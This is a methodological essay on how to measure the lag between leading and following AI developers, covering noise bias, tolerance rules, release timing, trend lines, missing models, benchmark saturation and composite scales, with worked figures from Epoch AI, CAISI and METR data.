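Noise biases time-to-match because the calculation uses only record scores. A model that gets lucky can set a record or cross a threshold early, but one that gets unlucky drops out of the calculation, so the errors do not average out. The first recorded crossing therefore tends to come too early, and this bias grows with the number of models a side has tested.

Suppose the threshold is 60%, every model's true level is 57%, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. A single model then has a 16% chance of scoring 60% or more. If testers try three of the follower's models, the chance that at least one crosses the threshold is about 40%. If they try ten of the leader's models, it is 82%. The two sides are equally good, but the leader will probably cross first, and testers will start timing a lag that does not exist.

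The same thing happens on a scale like the ECI. If ten closed and three open models all have a true score of 150, and the standard error is 1.5 points, the highest closed score will average 152.3 and the highest open score 151.3. With scores rising 14 points a year, this one-point gap between equal sides adds about a month to the lag.

Closed models usually outnumber open ones, which gives them more chances to set a record by luck. Of the models released in 2026 with a score in Epoch AI's May data, at least 15 were closed and about five were open. The real advantage is smaller, because only models near the frontier can set a record by luck, and many of the 15 were small, cheap versions such as GPT-5.4 nano. Still, this bias probably makes the strict lag between open and closed models somewhat too long. A tolerance of about a point would offset it in the example above, so the bias justifies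 a small tolerance better than one of two or three points.

If testers tried more of the follower's models, the bias would reverse. The follower would tend to cross each threshold too early, making the measured lag too short.

### The spacing of thresholds

The threshold procedure checks only whether each model has reached a given score, so it has no explicit tolerance, but the spacing between thresholds acts as one. With a threshold every five points, a closed model at 59% and an open model at 55% have both reached 55%, so the procedure records a match although the open model is four points behind. But if the closed model scores 55.0% and the open model 54.9%, it records no match at 55%. The tolerance can be anything from zero to almost five points, depending on where the scores fall.

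Closer thresholds reduce this hidden tolerance but make the result more sensitive to noise. With a threshold at every whole point and a standard error of 3 points, many recorded crossings would come from differences that a second run of the test could reverse, so they would add little information to the average. A reasonable compromise is to set the thresholds about as far apart as the noise in the difference between two scores, and to check whether shifting them all by a point or two changes the average. If it does, the average depends on where the thresholds are placed as much as on the follower's pace.

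### Reporting a range

No single rule is correct, so the most informative result is a range over several rules. Epoch AI published both of its figures, but the six-month figure appears only in the method notes, so anyone quoting the headline will say four months. "Four to six months, depending on whether a model must only come close to the leader or equal it" is much harder to misread. For Kimi K2.6 on its release date, the lag ranges from 2.4 months with a three-point tolerance to 5.0 months with none.

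Which end of the range to use depends on the purpose. A government that wants to know whether an open model might already have a dangerous ability should use a lenient rule, such as the 5% test, because overlooking a match could be harmful. Someone who claims that a follower has caught up should meet a stricter standard, such as a win in 95% of the resampled sets. Under the rule that requires a two-point lead, Kimi K2.6 had certainly passed o3-pro (June 2025) but not yet GPT-5, and was more than eight months behind.

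Analysts should use the same rule for every period and comparison, since raising the tolerance from one point to two would have cut the 2026 average by about two months. It also helps to name the models on either side of the cutoff and give their score margins and release dates, so that readers can apply their own tolerance. In the May 2026 data, Kimi K2.6 was 1.4 points ahead of GPT-5 Pro and 1.9 points behind Gemini 3 Pro.

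## Gaps between releases and models that were never tested

Even with exact scores and an agreed tolerance, the measured lag would depend on when developers release their models. Progress inside a laboratory may be fairly steady, but outsiders can score only what a developer has released, so each side's frontier rises in steps. The follower's measured lag drops when it sets a new record and grows daily until the next one.

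Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, shows how large such a drop can be. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the best Chinese score on 15 July was 153.55, from Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. American models had passed that score 7.1 months earlier. Kimi K3 scores 157.33, which cut China's lag to 4.4 months the next day, even though Chinese developers had not made almost three months of progress in one day.

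### Equal progress, different lags

Suppose a leader improves its public model slightly every day, so that its frontier is a straight line. Two followers, North and South, are always exactly four months behind it in their own laboratories. Both release a model every six months, North in January and July and South in April and October. Their lags on the first day of each month are:

| Date | North | South |
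|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 7 months | 4 months |
| 1 July | 4 months | 7 months |
| 1 October | 7 months | 4 months |

Although North and South are equally good throughout, a comparison made in July would put North three months ahead, and one made in October would put South ahead by the same amount.

Averaging over a whole year removes this difference, because both lags rise from four months to ten and average seven. But the average still depends on how often a developer releases. If a follower is u months behind in its laboratory and releases every k months, its lag rises from u to u + k between releases and averages u + k/2. If South released every two months instead, its average lag would fall from seven months to five, even though its researchers worked no faster.

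The shorter lag is real for people who want to use South's models, since they would benefit from the new schedule, but it doesn't show that South's researchers are catching up with the leader's any faster.

### Bracketing, interpolation and trend lines

The leader's frontier also rises in steps, and the follower's score usually falls between two of them. In the Substack analysis *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) describes three ways to deal with this. In the example below, the leader releases a model that scores 150 on 1 January and one that scores 160 on 1 May. The follower reaches 154 on 1 September.

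A bracket gives the follower's lag behind both of the leader's models. The follower is four months behind the stronger model and eight months behind the weaker one, so its lag is between four and eight months, assuming only that the leader passed 154 at some point between the two releases. Epoch AI's daily procedure and the method of counting back from each release both start from the stronger model, so without a tolerance they always give the lower end of the bracket. A bracket is too wide to be useful when the leader releases rarely, and it has no lower end if the follower has beaten everything the leader has released.

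Interpolation picks a date inside the bracket. If the weaker model scored W on date w and the stronger one scored S on date s, the leader's estimated date for the follower's score F is:

w + (s − w) × (F − W) / (S − W)

In the example, 154 is four-tenths of the way from 150 to 160. Four-tenths of the way from January to May is about 18 February, which gives a lag of 6.4 months. This assumes the leader improved steadily between the two releases, which is doubtful when the stronger model was a new kind of model.

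DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scores 133.12 on the ECI, which falls between the scores of two successive record-setting closed models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the closed record at 130.00 in June, and OpenAI's first reasoning models raised it to 136.64 on 12 September. Interpolating between these releases suggests that closed models reached 133.12 at the end of July, which gives a lag of 4.9 months, within a bracket of 3.4 to 6.2 months. But the jump came from a new way of training, so there may have been no closed model at that level in July, even an unreleased one.

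The last method fits a line to the record-setting models on each side and measures the horizontal distance between the two lines. North's and South's releases all lie on the same line, four months behind the leader's, so both followers get a lag of four months whatever their schedules. scaling01 prefers trend lines for this kind of reason and because they show whether the lag is growing. If the leader's line rises by r_L points a year and the follower's by r_F, the backward-looking lag grows by 1 − r_F/r_L months every month. A follower that gains 12 points a year behind a leader that gains 14 would fall a further 1.7 months behind each year.

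CAISI (2026) estimated the lag in two ways when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. It fitted least-squares lines to the American and Chinese frontiers and found that the United States led by roughly eight months. It also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. The agreement suggests that neither the choice of line nor the timing of GPT-5's release distorted the result much, though both estimates use the same test scores.

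### Where trend lines go wrong

A straight line represents a constant pace of progress, so it gives poor estimates around the time the pace changes. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models reached the score of DeepSeek's R1 in mid-November 2024, so R1 was 2.2 months behind the line when it came out in January 2025. Extending the older, much flatter line for non-reasoning models would have put R1 nine months ahead of the frontier.

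It is not always clear when the pace changed. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. scaling01 suggests that another may have happened in November 2025, when models became much better at working as agents. Epoch AI's current line is fitted to 13 models, and an analyst who starts a new line at every suspected change will have few models left to fit it to.

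Bounded scores cause a different problem. A percentage can't go above 100, so progress in points slows near the top even if the models keep improving at the same rate. A straight line fitted to the middle of the scale will run too high there, and will eventually predict scores above 100. One remedy is to fit an S-shaped curve, as scaling01 did for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. An equivalent remedy is to convert each score p, written as a fraction, with the logit function before fitting a line:

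logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75, almost twice the 0.41 gained by going from 50% to 60%. The conversion assumes that the maximum score is attainable, which is not true of a test with faulty questions. The ECI has no upper limit, so it doesn't need the conversion.

A trend line also hides a real change in the follower's rate of progress until several more models follow the new trend. If Kimi K3 marked the start of faster Chinese progress, a line through all the earlier Chinese records would have made China look further behind than it was.

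### Kimi K3 on the ECI

scaling01 applied all three methods to Kimi K3 within days of its release. Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for the model, so the analysis used the author's own estimate, 155.53, with a 90% interval from 153.87 to 158.21. It came from fitting the index to results that Epoch AI and Moonshot had published on a handful of benchmarks. Before those results were available, scaling01 had converted Kimi K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index instead and got 158.33. At 14 points a year, the difference between the two estimates is equivalent to 2.4 months.

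At 155.53, Kimi K3 was between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The results were:

| Method | Lag on 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Back to the stronger model, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.37 months |
| Back to the weaker model, GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.29 months |
| Interpolation between the two | 5.27 months |
| Distance between the two countries' trend lines | 6.08 months |

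The interpolated lag is close to the long end of the bracket because Kimi K3's estimated score is barely above GPT-5.3 Codex's. The trend-line lag is longer than the long end. This would be expected if Kimi K3 scored above the Chinese trend line, because the trend-line method compares the lines and not the newest model.

Epoch AI later scored Kimi K3 at 157.33, almost two points above the estimate. That score is still between those of the same two OpenAI models, so the bracket is unchanged, but interpolation now gives a lag of 4.9 months. The same score was 5.1 months behind Epoch AI's American trend line.

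The bracket's width reflects only the 28 days between two releases, not the uncertainty in the scores, so it looks more precise than it is. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's later score is 154.74 to 159.70. At the bottom of that range, Kimi K3 would fall between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, and at the top, between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. If the other models' scores are held fixed, the lag could be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.9 months. The realistic range is somewhat narrower because all strong models share some of the error.

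scaling01 also made a forward-looking estimate, for the time Chinese models would need to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI had published no ECI score for that model either. scaling01 converted Anthropic's own version of the index and arrived at 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's release on 7 April 2026, with a 90% range from 8.7 to 14.4 months.

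The forward-looking lag is so much longer than the backward-looking one partly because Mythos Preview was ahead of the American trend. Epoch AI's trend line did not reach 161 until mid-May, more than five weeks after Mythos Preview came out. The Chinese line also rises more slowly than the American one in scaling01's data, so the time it takes to match a given American level keeps growing.

The range of 8.7 to 14.4 months is calculated with Mythos Preview's score fixed at 161, so it leaves out much of the uncertainty. Moonshot's trend line, which rises 13.8 points a year, reaches 161 after 8.6 months. Moonshot would need only 6.0 months if Mythos Preview's true score were 158, and 12.9 months if it were 166.

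Some evidence already suggests that the 11-month forecast was too long. By Raschka's dates, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index by 4 November, less than seven months after Mythos Preview came out. scaling01 put Fable 5 within about a point of Mythos Preview on the ECI. But this doesn't properly test the forecast, because the Progress Index is a different scale from the ECI, and Kimi K3 had also looked closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's main index than on the ECI.

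### Laboratories against a trend line

Analysts can place many laboratories at once by measuring each one's best score against the same trend line. The table does this for 9 June 2026, the last day of the period to which Epoch AI fitted its line, using the scores from September:

| Laboratory | Best model by 9 June | ECI | Lag behind the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | −0.4 months |
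| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 0.2 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.61 | 6.2 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.55 | 7.1 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.00 | 9.3 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.24 | 10.8 months |

Anthropic's lag is negative because Fable 5 scored above the trend line for that date. The line did not reach Fable 5's score of 162.48 until 22 June. OpenAI's o1 was further ahead of the line, by 1.4 months, when it came out in December 2024. A negative lag here means only that a model was better than the trend, unlike a negative lag between two developers.

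A laboratory can also have the best model and still be behind the trend line. On 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had the highest ECI score of any released model but was just over three months behind the trend. The trend line runs through the record-setting models, with some above it and others below, so a lag of zero means that a laboratory is on the trend rather than level with the leader.

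Release timing affects these figures as much as any others. When Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February, Google was 2.6 months behind the line. Google released nothing with a higher score after that, and by 9 June its lag had grown by 3.6 months, to 6.2 months.

A trend line for a single laboratory is even more fragile, because it rests on fewer models. scaling01 found that Anthropic was gaining 18.1 ECI points a year without Mythos Preview, which had no published score, and 25 points a year with an estimate for it included, more than a third faster.

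### When the true first model is missing

Everything so far assumes that testers scored every model that matters, but they rarely do. If a benchmark skips the leader's first model to reach a score, the measured lag is too short because it starts from a later release. Skipping the follower's first model to reach that score makes the lag too long, since the match is dated too late.

In its WeirdML results, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* dates GPT-4 to 13 June 2023, three months after its release, because that was the date of the earliest version still available that could take in enough text for the test. Counting from June instead of March shortens Llama 3.1 405B's lag behind GPT-4 from 16.3 months to 13.3.

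The ECI also omits some models, because Epoch AI scores only those with enough public benchmark results. Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models, so its figures may understate the lag. Its September data omit Mythos Preview, and the first model above 161 is GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April. If scaling01's estimate is right, the leader reached 161 on 7 April, and any lag calculated from those data at that score would be 16 days too short.

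Some models are scored on very little testing. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from a single 41-task benchmark, because the model's hosting limited which tests the two institutes could run. Other models' ratings are based on more tasks from more areas, and Kimi K3's has a wider confidence interval. A date based on such a rating is less certain than the others on the same chart.

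### Accepting and rejecting data points

Hardly any of the 17 benchmarks compared in Ihle's *How far behind are open models?* had tested all the major open and closed models. For each threshold, the researchers asked whether the first closed and first open models recorded as reaching it would plausibly still have been first if the benchmark had tested every relevant model. They rejected the data point if a missing major model would probably have changed the lag by a significant amount, which left about 110 data points.

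Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, made the initial judgements and wrote a justification for each, which the researchers published with their code. The researchers reviewed the judgements and overruled some of them, each time accepting a point that Claude had rejected, because they thought it had been a little too cautious.

This is better than treating every recorded crossing as genuine, and the published reasons let others check the decisions. But the result now depends on guesses about how untested models would have scored, and careful reviewers could disagree about many of them. The overrulings also all went in one direction, and a reviewer who can see the length of a lag may find it harder to judge the point on its merits. As a safeguard, reviewers could decide which points to accept from the list of tested models alone, before calculating any lags. They could also publish the average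 with and without the disputed points.

Filling the gaps with scores from elsewhere introduces other errors. For Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the data included almost no Chinese open models, so the researchers added five scores by hand from public sources, including developers' own reports. Every first crossing by an open model on that benchmark comes from those five scores.

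The researchers were stricter about ARC-AGI-2. They left out CAISI's score of 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro because they were reluctant to mix CAISI's results with official ones. CAISI had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 63%, while the model's official score was about 69%. In a discussion below the study, the researchers agreed that an official score of 40% or 52% for DeepSeek V4 Pro would have added lags of about five months behind closed models from November 2025. They had expected DeepSeek V4 Pro to shorten the measured lag more than it had so far. Leaving out CAISI's score kept the data consistent but omitted evidence that open models had moved closer.

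### Which date to use

A model can have several dates: when its developer finished it, announced it, first let people use it and, for an open-weight model, published the weights. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, 11 days after releasing the model as a service. Measuring the lag to that planned date would move the bracket from 4.4–5.3 months to 4.7–5.7 months.

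The difference can be much larger. In Epoch AI's comparison of China and the United States, OpenAI's o3 was announced on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, which matched o3 under the one-point rule on the later scores, came out 7.5 months after o3's release but 11.4 months after its announcement. Using the announcement date is also risky because the developer may change the model before releasing it.

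For Mythos Preview, scaling01 used the official release date of 7 April 2026, although Anthropic's employees had access to a version from 24 February. Starting from February would lengthen the forward-looking estimate from 11 months to more than 12. But the February version may not have been the same model, and outsiders seldom know when other developers' models were first available internally.

The right date depends on the question. A company choosing a model should use the day the service opened. A government worried about copies that nobody can recall should date the follower's model from the day its weights became public. A comparison of two closed developers should use the same kind of date for both, since counting from one company's announcement to the other's release would add a delay unrelated to how good the models are.

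## Benchmarks that stop telling strong models apart

Even with the right dates, a lag means little if the benchmark no longer separates the models. A benchmark is saturated when strong models score so near the maximum that their scores hardly differ. A follower that also scores near the maximum looks level with the leader, even if it is many months behind.

### Why scores flatten near the maximum

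As models improve, their scores on a fixed test follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. A small gain near the top can reflect a large increase in the odds of success, meaning the number of successes per failure. A 25-point gain from 50% to 75% triples the odds from 1 to 3, and a two-point gain from 97% to 99% also roughly triples them, from about 32 to 99.

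On the combined scale in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. In May 2026, CAISI placed GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If that ratio held on a test where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 50%, GPT-5.5 would score 93%. With the same ratio on a test where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96%, GPT-5.5 would score 99.7%, a lead of less than four percentage points.

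Faulty questions and small tests can hide even those few points. If three of a test's 60 questions have wrong official answers, a model that makes no mistakes scores 95%. Each question is also worth about 1.7 points, so a single lucky answer can make up much of the remaining difference.

### How the ceiling closes a measured lag

Suppose a leader releases a model every four months, each with three times the odds of the one before. The follower releases equally good models exactly eight months later. Both sides take the 60-question test with three wrong official answers, and the leader's first model, in January of year 1, gets 75% of the sound questions right. To the nearest whole question, the expected numbers of correct answers are:

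| Date | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| September, year 1 | 55 | 43 |
| January, year 2 | 56 | 51 |
| May, year 2 | 57 | 55 |
| September, year 2 | 57 | 56 |
| January, year 3 | 57 | 57 |

The score gap shrinks from 12 questions to none, although the follower is still eight months behind and the leader's odds are still nine times the follower's.

If scores are exact, time-to-match stays accurate for longer than the score gap does. The follower reaches scores of 55, 56 and 57 eight months after the leader, so a rule that requires it to reach the leader's full score gives the right lag each time. But the standard error of the difference is about one and a half questions in May of year 2, so an analyst might reasonably allow a tolerance of two questions. The follower would then count as having matched the leader in May, eight months before it reaches the leader's score.

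From January of year 3, the threshold procedure produces no new lags from this test, because no higher score is possible. The daily procedure will record a lag of zero every day the test remains in use, even if the follower never releases another model.

### Competition mathematics in CAISI's tables

In its July 2026 assessment, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and three American models three sets of advanced school competition problems, along with harder tests in other subjects. PortBench, which is private, asks models to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. ExploitBench asks them to build attacks on the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. The scores, in percent, were:

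| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (58 problems) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.0 | 98.7 |
| PUMaC 2024 (55 problems) | 95.5 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 96.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 scored higher than both Anthropic models on SMT and lower than both on PUMaC. Its 2.1-point lead over Opus 4.8 on SMT is only 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, calculated from CAISI's published errors. On PortBench, Opus 4.8 leads by 19 points, which is more than three times the standard error, and its lead on ExploitBench is almost 12 times the standard error.

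The SMT scores are consistent with 232 attempts per model, four at each problem, with GLM-5.2 getting 227 right and Opus 4.8 getting 222. The difference would then be five attempts, or little more than one problem's worth. CAISI's standard errors are also consistent with a formula that treats the 232 attempts as independent. If CAISI used that formula, the standard errors are too small, because four attempts at one problem give less information than single attempts at four different problems.

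On the mathematics tests, the prompt affected scores more than the choice of model did. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The models' scores differ by less than four points in each of the three mathematics rows.

A lag measured with SMT alone would be close to zero, but on CAISI's combined scale, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. Similarly, in the May evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between one and five points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on each of the three mathematics tests, but CAISI rated Opus 4.6 higher overall by 199 points, which is about three times the odds.

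The harder tests cover programming and hacking, so they do not prove that the Chinese models trail in mathematics. The models may be equally good at competition problems, or some scores may be high because questions leaked. The mathematics scores are compatible with both no lag and a lag of many months.

### GSM8K and how common saturation is

GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was an early case. *Open and Closed* (2026), a comparison by the technology analyst firm RedMonk, finds that models had effectively solved the test within 16 months, counting from GPT-3.5 in December 2022. By late 2024 an open DeepSeek model had matched Claude Sonnet's score of about 96%. An IBM model with 8 billion parameters scored 93% in May 2026, so the test barely separates a small model from the leading ones of late 2024.

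Part of the missing 4% came from errors in the test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in about 5% of GSM8K questions. In one, a farmer has ten stalls of cows and then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". The researchers removed or corrected such questions in samples from 15 older benchmarks. On most of the cleaned tests, no leading model of January 2025 got everything right. The faulty questions had hidden the models' real failures, and testers had moved on to harder benchmarks without finding them.

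Saturation also complicates RedMonk's finding that open models are catching up faster. On three older tests, open models took between 13 and 18 months to match GPT-4, but at most seven months to match GPT-4o. Open developers may well have become faster, but a ceiling on scores would also shorten the lags, because GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4, leaving less room above it. The shortest lag, two months, was on HumanEval, a programming test that RedMonk describes as largely solved. RedMonk chose benchmarks with a long record of scores and left out newer, harder ones, which made its tests more likely to be saturated.

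Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 benchmarks. They divided the difference between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, which gives R, and defined a saturation index as:

S = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the top five models are practically tied and near 0 when they are far apart. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks it was 0.7 or more, which the researchers call high. Larger tests were less saturated. The four private benchmarks were no less saturated than the public ones, although four is too few to show much.

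The count of 29 depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, the researchers used the square root of the number of questions as the effective test size, which makes the standard errors much larger. For the five models in CAISI's July table, this gives SMT an index of 0.84. Counting all 58 problems gives 0.27, which the researchers would call low. They found that only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band after this change, though the ranking hardly moved. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated. CAISI's hacking test CTF-Archive is far from saturated by either version of the index, with the same five models scoring from 32% to 70.5%.

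### Tests that are too hard

The S-curve is just as flat at the bottom. Going from 1% to 3% roughly triples the odds but adds only two points to the score. On a test with 50 questions, a model with a true success rate of 3% has a 22% chance of getting none right, while a model with a rate of 1% has a 39% chance of getting at least one right, so the weaker model could be the first to score above zero.

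If every model scores zero, the threshold procedure gives no lag because neither side has reached the threshold. The daily procedure again gives a lag of zero. A multiple-choice test with four options has the same problem when every model scores about 25%, because guessing alone gives that score.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) ran into this floor at METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where one task was to design a new evaluation for AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Some models may have come much closer than others, but they all score zero on a count of useful designs.

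Benchmark scores can rise quickly from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. The best reported score on the MATH benchmark was 6.2% when it was new, and leading models scored above 90% by early 2025, according to Vendrow and colleagues. A benchmark gives useful lags only between those two stages, while both developers' scores are rising steeply.

### Retiring saturated tests

Dropping a test once it is saturated, the obvious remedy, changes which lags are counted. Suppose the lag is zero on a saturated mathematics test and eight months on a programming test, for an average of four months. Dropping the mathematics test raises the average to eight months, although neither developer has released anything.

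CAISI's estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags by eight months and GLM-5.2 by six are hard to compare because they come from different sets of tests. Between May and July, CAISI replaced the visual-puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 with ExploitBench in its table of nine benchmarks, and part of the difference in lag may come from that change.

If testers retire a benchmark as soon as the leader nears the top score, slow matches never enter the average, and the follower looks faster than it is. It would be better to keep testing the follower's models and count only crossings in the middle of the scale, such as those between 20% and 80%.

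New tests also saturate. Of the benchmarks less than two years old in Akhtar and colleagues' sample, 43% already had a high index.

### Converting scores to log-odds

Another remedy is to convert percentages to log-odds with the logit function, as for trend lines. A fixed tolerance in percentage points is a bad idea because a two-point gap is a much larger difference in log-odds at 97% than at 50%.

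Converting scores to log-odds cannot change a strict lag between actual releases, because it preserves the order of the scores. It also magnifies noise near the top of the scale. On a test with 58 problems, the standard error in log-odds is about 0.26 for a model scoring 50% and 0.77 for a model scoring 97%. For a leader whose odds of a correct answer triple every four months, these errors correspond to about one month and almost three months of progress.

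A perfect score, such as GPT-5.5's on OTIS-AIME, has infinite log-odds, so an analyst must drop it or replace it with an arbitrary number. Putting many tests on one scale, as item response theory (IRT) does, reduces some of these problems.

### Time horizons

A time horizon replaces the percentage with a length of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR gives each model tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits an S-curve to the results. If t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the probability of success is:

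p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When the task length t equals the horizon h, the predicted success rate is 50%. A horizon has no maximum, and it is measured where a model's success curve is steep, so it can still distinguish two strong models that would both score about 99% on a benchmark.

METR can estimate the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, only if the model fails enough of the longer tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In February it reported that even the larger set was nearly saturated. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval that ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. If horizons double every four months, the rate that Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart, this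 interval spans about 15 months of progress.

A few tasks can change such an estimate substantially. In March 2026, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the publicly available tasks, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to about seven. At the same doubling rate, that difference equals three months of lag. Almost all of the drop came from removing a handful of AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done especially well. Since May 2026, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks.

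Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This can distort a trend line or a conversion from hours to months, but it does not affect the dates on which two developers reach the same horizon.

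### Comparing how models reach correct answers

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a paper from October, tests whether a saturated benchmark still holds useful information in the models' written work. Two models may both solve a problem while one takes a more direct route or checks its answer better. The researchers ran the experiment on past data, so that they could compare each prediction with the model's measured ability:

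1. They took 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 as targets, and used models from the preceding half-year as references.
2. They treated a question as saturated if the three best reference models had all answered it correctly.
3. They showed an AI judge pairs of correct solutions to saturated questions, and asked which came from the more capable model.
4. They used the reference models, whose abilities they knew, to convert the judge's choices into a predicted ability for each target.
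5. They compared the prediction with the target's ability on harder questions, which the judge had not seen.

Every solution was correct, so scores alone could not separate the targets. The baseline prediction was therefore the average ability of the reference models, with a mean squared error of 1.37. The error was 1.01 when solutions were scored one at a time, 0.86 using simple features of the text, such as its length, and 0.26 with pairwise judging. The improvement from pairwise judging was clear in coding and cybersecurity but not statistically significant in mathematics or science.

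The remaining errors are still large for measuring lags. In coding, the typical error was about 0.37 on the paper's ability scale, while the best open-weight score in the sample rose by 0.79 from one half-year to the next, so the error equals almost three months of progress. In science, the typical error was 0.46 and the best score rose by only 0.21, so the error equals more than a year of progress.

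The method also failed when reasoning models first appeared in early 2025. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 badly underestimated the new models' mathematical ability, with a mean squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for other models from the same months. Analysts relying on the method then would have missed much of the jump in ability. Closed developers usually hide their models' reasoning, which makes the models harder to judge, but pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six closed models in a separate coding test.

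## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Few benchmarks stay useful long enough to compare two developers over several years. Each benchmark also covers a narrow range of skills, and testers rarely run every important model on it. Many analysts therefore combine benchmarks into a composite and measure the lag on that. CAISI's scale, the ECI and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are composites that combine scores in different ways.

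Some composites can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose model A scored 80% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one. Model B took only the hard test and scored 50%, and model C took only the easy test and scored 60%. B beat A on the hard test and A beat C on the easy one, so B is probably better than C.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was far better. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both do very well on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Linking overlapping tests in a chain, which the paper calls "stitching" benchmarks together, can place all four models on one scale.

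### CAISI's scale

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. CAISI treats AI models as the students and uses the simplest version of the theory, in which difficulty is the only thing that distinguishes one question from another. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the model's probability of success is:

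p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same question, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds is the same for every question. Since 400 points on CAISI's scale stand for a tenfold difference in odds, any two scores give:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

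GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which this formula converts to the 14-fold ratio, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task one time in ten, its odds are 1 to 9 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 9, a success rate of 61%. CAISI gives each score a margin of 28 points, so the true ratio could be between about 11 and 18 if the two errors are independent.

The ratio applies to single tasks, and scores on a whole benchmark differ by less than it implies. On PortBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. With 14 times the odds, GPT-5.5 would have scored 92%. Much of the discrepancy could come from the mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half of a test's tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve 99% of the easy tasks and 61% of the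 hard ones, for an average of 80%.

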